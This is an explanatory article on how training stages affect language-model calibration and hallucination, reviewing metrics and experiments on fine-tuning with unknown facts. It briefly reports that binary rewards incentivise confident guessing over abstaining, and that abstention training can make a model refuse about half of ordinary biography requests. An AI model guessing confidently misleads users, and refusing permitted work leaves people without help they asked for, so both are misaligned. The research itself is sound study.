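# How demonstration, preference and right-or-wrong training change a language model's calibration and hallucination

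## The training stages, and how calibration and hallucination are measured

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. The further training makes the model useful, but it also tends to disturb how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and how readily it states falsehoods.

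### What each stage gives the model to learn from

Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token of existing text. At each position, the training software takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and computes a loss of −ln *p*, known as the cross-entropy loss. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. A base model does little besides continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

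Demonstration training, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), applies this loss to different text. The model learns to reproduce, token by token, example answers written by people or another model. If an example gives a date, training makes the model more likely to produce that date, whether or not it could have done so after pretraining.

In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Neither method supplies the correct answer, so if a rater prefers a fluent false answer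 to a clumsy true one, training pushes the model toward the false one.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a checker, such as a program that runs the code or compares the final answer with a reference. The simplest version uses a binary correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a common algorithm, GRPO, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the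 others less probable. An abstention in that group gets the same −0.58 as a wrong answer, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grading the two alike rewards guessing.

Developers usually run the stages in roughly this order, though many repeat or mix them.

### Hallucination, abstention, calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as true. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek "What does PGGB stand for?" Each model gave a different wrong expansion, one of which was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". (The Production Guild of Great Britain uses the initials.) None of the models abstained (declined to answer, for example by writing "I don't know").

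A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single one, and it is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

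Calibration does not prevent hallucination either. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text. A base model might give each date a probability of 1/365, which is excellent calibration because each date is right about one time in 365. But to answer the question, the model has to draw one date. It states that date without showing the reader any doubt, and it is wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme cases. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error and hallucinates all the time, while a model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error and never hallucinates. Calibrated confidence makes it possible for a model to abstain at the right moments, but something else in training has to make it do so.

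### Why pretraining tends to produce calibration

Suppose a base model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain why such a gap should not remain after pretraining. Lowering the probability to 0.6 on all of these questions would reduce the loss without any new knowledge, and training has not finished if so simple a correction still helps. With two possible answers per question, the average cross-entropy would fall from 0.696 to 0.673.

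Kalai and colleagues take all the statements to which the model assigns more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to 1. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 equals the total probability the model puts on those statements minus their share of the training distribution. If the model puts 0.5 on them and their share is 0.4, the slope is 0.1, and reducing *s* a little lowers the loss. The slope is zero only when the two numbers are equal. The size of the gap between them, δ, is thus a measure of miscalibration that training drives towards zero.

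Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its outputs can reduce its loss by much. The result holds for cross-entropy and every other proper loss, meaning any loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Błasiok and colleagues consider it plausible that large, well-trained networks reach the point where such adjustments gain little, but this is an assumption, and the evidence for language models is mostly experimental.

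That evidence is fairly strong within limits. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the 50 samples gave that answer. This exception fits the theory, because the correction above is easy to learn only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first token, and it usually cannot do so when it works out a mathematics problem step by step.

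The argument depends on cross-entropy loss. Demonstration training uses the same loss, so the argument extends to it in principle, at least for questions that resemble the demonstrations. The argument gives no reason to expect calibration from preference training or RLVR, but it does not rule calibration out.

### Facts that appear once

A model can be calibrated in this sense without having learned anything about the language. If it gave every possible text the same probability, it would also have δ = 0. A calibrated base model's errors therefore depend on what the training data allowed it to learn, and for one class of facts this dependence can be quantified.

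The class is arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, contrast the year in which *The Shining* came out, which a model can only pick up from text that mentions it, with the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, which a model can work out without having met it. For arbitrary facts Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model hallucinates at a rate at least about equal to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear over and over, and models rarely miss them. (The formal share counts mentions, so that a celebrity's birthday repeated eighty times weighs eighty times as much as one printed in a single obituary.)

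The proof, given in full in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday mentions are one-offs, about 20% of later birthday questions will concern people absent from the data. For those people, the right date is independent of everything the model learned. Using the model's probabilities to sort valid dates from invalid ones therefore works no better than a coin toss on that 20%, which means a sorting error of at least about 10% overall. A general theorem then shows that generating valid statements is harder than recognising them, with a rate of false statements at least about twice the sorting error, or 20% in this case.

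With its correction terms, the bound holds with probability of at least 99% and reads

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; s_1 - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s_1$ is the once-seen share, $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and $N$ the number of training examples. The third term is not small unless $N$ is very large. With a million examples, a once-seen share of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of only about 8%; with a hundred million, about 18%. There is also an upper bound that nearly matches, but Kalai and colleagues prove it for one algorithm that they construct, which memorises the answers it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest. Real models can do worse.

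They can also hallucinate less by giving up calibration, since the bound subtracts δ. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large because the training text mostly contains answers. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration as measured by δ, which compares the model's probabilities with the frequency of statements in text, whereas calibration in the everyday sense compares confidence with accuracy. After later training, a model can depart from the text it learned from, and so escape the bound that constrains base models, while still reporting its confidence accurately.

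In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation on small, controllable models. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 facts about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Hallucination rose about half as fast as that share, as expected if miscalibration also rose, which it did. They then deliberately introduced miscalibration by repeating some training examples. In a small transformer fine-tuned on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition raised hallucination, and only early repetition lowered it, by 8 to 10%. The experiment supports the direction of the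 theory better than it supports any particular method of reducing hallucination.

The bound doesn't cover every cause of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), who proved the first version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that books and articles seldom appear only once in training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Those inventions must have a cause other than rarity, perhaps that a network stores titles less faithfully than a database would. The theory also treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which is wrong in science. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models trained on more once-seen facts in materials science and genomics made more correct predictions about data they could not have met. A developer who removes rare facts from the data to reduce hallucination may also lose some of those predictions.

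### Where to read a model's confidence

So far "confidence" has meant a probability inside the model. Papers on later training use the word for at least three quantities.

Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. The simplest version multiplies them together, which lowers the score of long answers. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, for example. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, which in this case is 0.9. A harder problem is that one answer can be worded in many ways. The probability of a single claim is split among wordings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

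Measuring agreement between repeated samples avoids this problem. The researcher asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7. This requires the model to generate 50 answers instead of one.

Stated confidence, called verbalized confidence in papers, is a probability or degree of certainty that the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". It is usually the only one of the three a user sees.

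Training can change the confidence a model states without changing the probabilities it assigns to its answers, or the reverse, because stated confidence is itself generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier studies that found good calibration in one of these signals and poor calibration in the other, and they ask researchers to specify which signal they used in every evaluation. A report that training harmed calibration is incomplete without this information.

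Even a single confidence signal can vary with how researchers measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the prompt reversed whether token or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Comparisons of a model before and after a training stage therefore need to use the same prompt, because a change in prompt could account for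 the difference.

### Scoring confidence: ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

The usual calibration scores require a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Most benchmarks could supply both, but few developers publish the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration results. They offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

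Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

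Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of those are right. Accuracy is 0.75 in the first group, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence, and 0.6 in the second, which matches it. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, the first group contributes 45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² = 12.6 and the second contributes 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6² = 9.6, so the score is (12.6 + 9.6) / 100 = 0.222. The table shows how the scores change if the model gives the same answers with different confidences.

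| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

The middle row corrects the overconfidence. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the confidences, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that no rescaling that preserves this order can change it. The last row replaces every confidence with the overall accuracy. ECE is still perfect, but the confidences no longer indicate which answers to trust. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reading ECE and AUROC together for this reason. The Brier score does get worse in the last row, but it combines calibration and discrimination, so it can't show on its own which of them changed.

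ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 33 of the second group had been right instead of 24, the ECE with two bins would be 0.18. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78 and the ECE would be zero, because the overconfidence in one group would cancel the underconfidence in the other.

ECE can improve during a training stage even when the model's confidence does not, which is its most awkward property for judging that stage. Suppose a model attaches 0.95 confidence to every answer. If training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15, yet the model still gives each wrong answer a confidence of 0.95. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes the general case, in which ECE mostly reflects accuracy once confidences bunch in a narrow range. Ma and colleagues therefore report overconfidence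 separately, with a positive calibration error (PCE) that adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This prevents underconfidence in some bins from hiding a rise in overconfidence in others. It does not fully solve the problem, since PCE equals ECE in the example above and falls with it. The average confidence on wrong answers, which stays at 0.95 in the example, is a useful figure to report alongside PCE.

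### What a hallucination rate is a rate of

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 40% if we divide by all questions, 44% if we divide by the questions it attempted (40 of 90), and 80% if we divide by the questions it did not answer correctly (40 of 50). Kalai and colleagues divide by all questions when they plot their results. Miao and Kearns, whose models generate statements without being asked a question, divide by the number of statements generated.

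The choice of denominator can considerably change the size of a difference between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues recorded errors on 20.8% of questions for GPT-5-mini and 76.8% for o4-mini, nearly four times as many. But GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, and o4-mini on 2.6%. As a share of attempted questions, the error rates work out to 57% and 79%, a much narrower gap. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they work out to 25% and 97%.

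The choice of denominator can also determine whether the hallucination rate rises or falls. If further training took a model from 50 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 10 abstentions on 100 questions to 70 right, 28 wrong and 2 abstentions, its hallucination rate would fall from 40% to 28% of all questions and from 44% to 29% of those it attempted, but rise from 80% to 93% of those it didn't answer correctly.

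## Choosing demonstrations: what happens when they contain facts the model does not know

Suppose a training demonstration asks where Benedict is located and gives the answer "Hubbard County". If the base model could already produce that answer, the example mostly teaches it the form of a reply. If it could not, the model can reduce the loss only by giving a specific answer for which pretraining gave it no basis. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, conjectured that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to hallucinate.

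A fact is unknown to a particular model if the model cannot produce it when asked, even if people know it well. Ordinary demonstrations contain many such facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims in 3,468 crowd-written example answers and classified about one in five as unknown to the base model Qwen 3 4B. The writer of an example can't tell which claims a model doesn't know, and these would differ for another model.

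The conjecture is about questions the model cannot answer, where it might guess or abstain. Most experiments have measured a different harm, in which the model starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Unknown facts in demonstrations contribute to both guessing and these new errors, but probably through different mechanisms.

### Sorting facts by how reliably the model produces them

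Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out which answers the model could already produce, they asked it each question in ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved questions of the same type. For each prompt, they recorded the model's default answer (the one it writes when it always picks the most probable next token) and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort each fact into one of four categories.

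| Category | Rule | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Default answer right with all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Default answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Default answer never right, but some random answer right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
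| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The "unknown" label proved reliable. Even after training, no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They compared two stopping points. The first was when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The second was after 50 epochs, and by then the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It never abstained, so every wrong answer was a hallucination.

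A larger share of unknown facts lowered test accuracy at both stopping points, and the drop was larger with longer training. This could have been because sets with more unknown facts had fewer known ones, so the researchers also removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference at the early stopping point but clearly improved accuracy at epoch 50.

The difference comes from the speed of learning. When accuracy peaked, the model reproduced most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy declined afterwards, as the model learned the rest. A simple equation fitted to the results after every epoch describes the relation:

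$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned to reproduce, each as a share of the whole training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points (0.5 × 8.3). In the actual run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at epoch 50.

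The harm also extended to kinds of fact that were absent from training. On seven such relations, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs, so training on the locations of places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence for the conjecture that the model learns a general behaviour of answering without grounds.

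Average accuracy understates the damage, because the test set includes many questions the model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time and looked separately at highly known test questions:

| Training examples | All test questions: early stop | All test questions: epoch 50 | Highly known questions: early stop | Highly known questions: epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
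| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on only unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt wrong. Training on maybe-known facts worked best. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. A developer who keeps only highly known facts therefore gives up some accuracy.

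### Replications on newer models

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model and trained it for far longer than developers normally do, but later experiments found the same harm under more ordinary conditions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The paper gives detailed figures for the smallest model. Its accuracy on highly known questions outside the training set reached 93% within the first one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When trained only on known facts, the model stayed at about 96% accuracy.

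Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that demonstrations containing unknown facts can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on facts it has learned, after only three epochs. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them by continuing its pretraining on short biographies. They used half of these 2,000 for the known demonstrations and the other half for the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people stayed unknown to the model. When the researchers replaced all the known birth years in the demonstrations with unknown ones, accuracy on birth years the model had learned fell from 55% to 25%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

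Dang and colleagues also varied how much of one attribute was unknown. A small number of unknown birth years did little harm as long as known birth years stayed in the training set, but did severe harm when the researchers deleted the known ones. The overall share of unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues varied, can therefore be a poor guide to the harm. A training set in which the model knows 95% of the facts may still do damage if the other 5% contains every example of one type of fact.

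The largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters. How much a current frontier model would lose remains untested in public.

### Why the model loses facts it knew

Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts about invented places did more harm when the places' names resembled real ones. If copying unknown answers taught a general behaviour of ungrounded answering, any unknown fact should do about the same harm. They assigned each invented place to a real country and gave some places names recombined from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, training on the realistic names lowered accuracy on known locations by up to 39 points, while training on the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. In a further test with 10,000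 facts and four degrees of resemblance to real names, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the resemblance increased.

They explain this by interference. A network represents similar names by similar vectors (lists of numbers), so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also moves Milan a little towards Greece. In a simplified model of the network's memory, learning that a new place belongs to country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for an old place $h$ by

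$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k$ stands for the vectors of the two places, $u$ for the vectors of the countries, and $\bar u$ for the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places' vectors are. If it is zero, the old fact is untouched. Once the model predicts the new fact with confidence, $\bar u$ is close to $u_a$ and the changes stop, which fits the levelling-off that Kaplan and colleagues observed. The formula explains the order of the losses better than their size. The random identifiers still had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, against 0.71 for the realistic names, yet they did almost no harm.

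This is strong evidence against Schulman's conjecture as an explanation for forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model could answer, so the conjecture may still be right about questions it could never answer.

Interference might also explain why the harm spreads to other kinds of question. Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people and then tested it on variants of those tasks. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording. Whether a variant kept the original task's meaning mattered much less. Short factual questions tend to share much of their wording, so interference may be enough to explain the spillover between relations that Gekhman and colleagues found, without the model having learned a general behaviour.

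Researchers disagree about which part of the network changes. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model of 44 million parameters on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, barely changed. The researchers also reproduced the forgetting in a tiny network with no attention, which suggests the damage is in the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge is stored. Dang and colleagues found that attention to the person's name declined as the share of unknown facts rose, and that penalising changes in the attention layers reduced the damage. Both findings may be correct, because the models differ greatly in size and training.

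Zucchet and colleagues' model lost old facts earlier in fine-tuning than Gekhman and colleagues' did, within the first few hundred steps and before it had learned much about the new people. If larger models also lose facts this soon, stopping early would protect old facts less than Gekhman and colleagues' results imply. But in the larger models tested so far, known facts survived the first epoch or two.

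### What the model does with a question it cannot answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the conjectured behaviour. They reasoned that a model with no useful association for a question can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. If the correct letters on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are evenly spread over A to D, a model that is guessing does best by giving each letter a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. If the correct letter is B half the time and C the other half, giving 50% to each lowers the loss to 0.69.

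Kang and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For unfamiliar questions, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters in the first copy's training data, but were all B or C in the second's. For familiar questions, they were spread evenly in both. On familiar test questions, both copies favoured the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, each copy's predictions approached the distribution of answers in its unfamiliar training questions, which was 25% for each letter in the first copy and an even split between B and C in the second.

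Another experiment used trivia questions with free-form answers. As the test questions became less familiar, a model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, attached to questions at random, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Learning to abstain on unfamiliar questions thus depends on whether the "I don't know" answers in the training data are attached to questions the model being trained cannot answer.

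These results support Schulman's conjecture for questions beyond the model's knowledge, and they also generalize it. The model imitates whatever response its unfamiliar examples contain, so these examples can teach it either to guess or to abstain.

Guessing can also begin in pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their small model learned facts about individuals in pretraining, it began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. It was less confident about these people than about those in the data, but still overconfident. This need not contradict the evidence that base models are well calibrated, because cross-entropy loss corrects overconfidence only on text like the training text, and every person in this experiment's training text appeared there more than once.

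### What to do with unknown demonstrations

A developer can start as Gekhman and colleagues did, by asking the base model each question with several prompts, sampling repeatedly, and sorting the examples by how often the answers are right. The developer should test the same model that will be trained, because different models know different facts. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, they mislabelled more known facts as unknown. Dang and colleagues' results suggest counting the unknown examples for each type of fact as well as overall. It also helps to set aside some highly known questions and test the model on them during training, because a fall in accuracy on them is the clearest sign that training is damaging what the model knew.

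**Dropping examples with unknown facts** prevents most of the damage. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, it did not reduce accuracy even when training stopped early. They report that the developers of Llama 3 aligned their demonstrations with what the model had learned in pretraining. Most of the added computation goes to testing what the model knows, which took more than 15 million model runs in their study. Filtering also leaves the model without examples of how to respond when it doesn't know.

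Even a filtered training set can cause some forgetting. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2-7B only on maybe-known facts and then sorted all the facts again by how well the model knew them. Of the weakly known facts, none of which were in the training set, 31% moved up to maybe known or highly known. But 21% of the highly known facts moved to a lower category. Some of this movement is chance, because repeated sampling can put the same fact in a different category. Li and colleagues then trained a second time on the facts that were now maybe known, mixed with a sample of highly known ones, and report that this increased the knowledge gained in fine-tuning by 24%.

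Mixing in old facts in this way is called replay, and the order of the examples seems to matter. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, replay helped the model recover old facts but did not stop it from losing them at first. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Putting known facts last is therefore an easy fix for a developer who cannot filter all the data.

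**Relabelling the unknown examples as "I don't know"** is the only one of these choices that teaches abstention. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, is an early version of the idea. Gekhman and colleagues tried relabelling on a training set that was half unknown. At the early stopping point, the share of test questions the model answered fell from 100% to 58.7%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. Out of every 100 questions, that means:

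| Training set | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Unknown answers replaced by "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Relabelling thus removed about 35 wrong answers at the cost of about 7 right ones. It also removed most of the penalty for long training, since accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% at epoch 50. The control with randomly placed abstentions in Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests a risk in reusing relabelled data. If a developer trains a different model on it, some of the "I don't know" answers will fall on facts that this model knows. (Developers can also teach abstention through rewards, which avoids fixing the labels in advance.)

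**Stopping early** requires nothing extra and worked well in Gekhman and colleagues' tests. But they point out that a training set with many tasks may have no single good stopping point, because accuracy peaks at different times on different tasks. Stopping early also doesn't encourage the model to abstain.

**Restricting what training can change** lets a developer keep the unknown examples in the training data. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned to answer questions in the right form but picked up only 1% of the unknown facts. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set stayed at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary training. For developers who do want the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which adds a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. The model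 learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty (within 1.5 points), and its accuracy on known facts fell only 2 points from its peak. *PRISM* (2026) describes a narrower change to the training loss that controls how confidence changes on the tokens that carry factual content.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested both of their methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. Standard training lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. The drop from standard training was about half as large as with the question sets built for the purpose, and accuracy ended only 2.6 points below that of the base model. Attention-only training lowered answer quality, as rated by a judging model, which chose its answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard training and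 52.3% for self-distillation.

**Moving the facts elsewhere** means either adding them through further pretraining or using retrieval, where the model looks them up in documents when it answers. Becker and colleagues recommend both based on earlier work, but tested neither. Retrieval doesn't change the model's stored facts, but it needs a reliable collection of documents. Further pretraining can make the model less accurate on facts it already knows. Dang and colleagues continued pretraining on question-and-answer pairs in which all the birth years were unknown to the model. Accuracy on known birth years was then 56%, compared with 66% when the pairs contained only known facts. With ten times as much data, accuracy was 13% after training on the unknown birth years and 82% after training on only known facts. They conclude that the number of training updates determines how severe the damage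 is. Their pairs were short and uniform, and varied prose might do less harm.

### Do the results carry over to long answers?

In most of these experiments the answer is a name, a year or a letter, but a long answer can contain a dozen claims, only some of which the model knows. Dropping the whole example wastes the known claims, and replacing the answer with "I don't know" teaches the model to refuse a request it could partly meet. Kang and colleagues noted that relabelling would require answers rewritten to omit only the unfamiliar details, and that these are expensive to collect.

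Becker and colleagues automated that rewriting. A second model splits each example answer into single claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. The researchers compared this method with UNIT, an earlier method that needs less computation and removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability. They trained Qwen 3 4B on each method's examples, then asked it to describe 500 entities of many kinds and write biographies of 500 people. Other models checked the claims against web pages or Wikipedia.

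| Demonstrations | Entities: claims supported | Entities: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% (8,059 claims) | 2 | 36.0% (5,061 claims) | 4 |
| UNIT | 81.2% (8,111 claims) | 0 | 45.1% (5,043 claims) | 3 |
| Rewritten after probing | 84.2% (6,157 claims) | 55 | 56.2% (2,561 claims) | 252 |

Removing unknown claims reduced hallucination in long answers too. But the model trained with the method that improved accuracy most refused to write half the biographies and produced half as many supported claims. In the biographies it did write, the number of supported claims stayed at about ten, while unsupported ones fell from about 18 to 8. Part of that drop came from which people it skipped, since the model trained on the original answers had hallucinated about nearly all of them. UNIT improved accuracy less but lost almost no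 supported claims, so it is the better choice where refusals would be a serious problem.

Becker and colleagues varied the share of unknown claims in the example answers while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed. When the example answers contained only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. With half known it was 39.5%, and with none known 39.1%. Almost the whole benefit came from removing the second half of the unknown claims, which looks different from the linear relation in short answers. The answers with no known claims were also shorter, so the comparison isn't exact. If the pattern holds, removing only some of the unknown claims from long demonstrations may achieve little.

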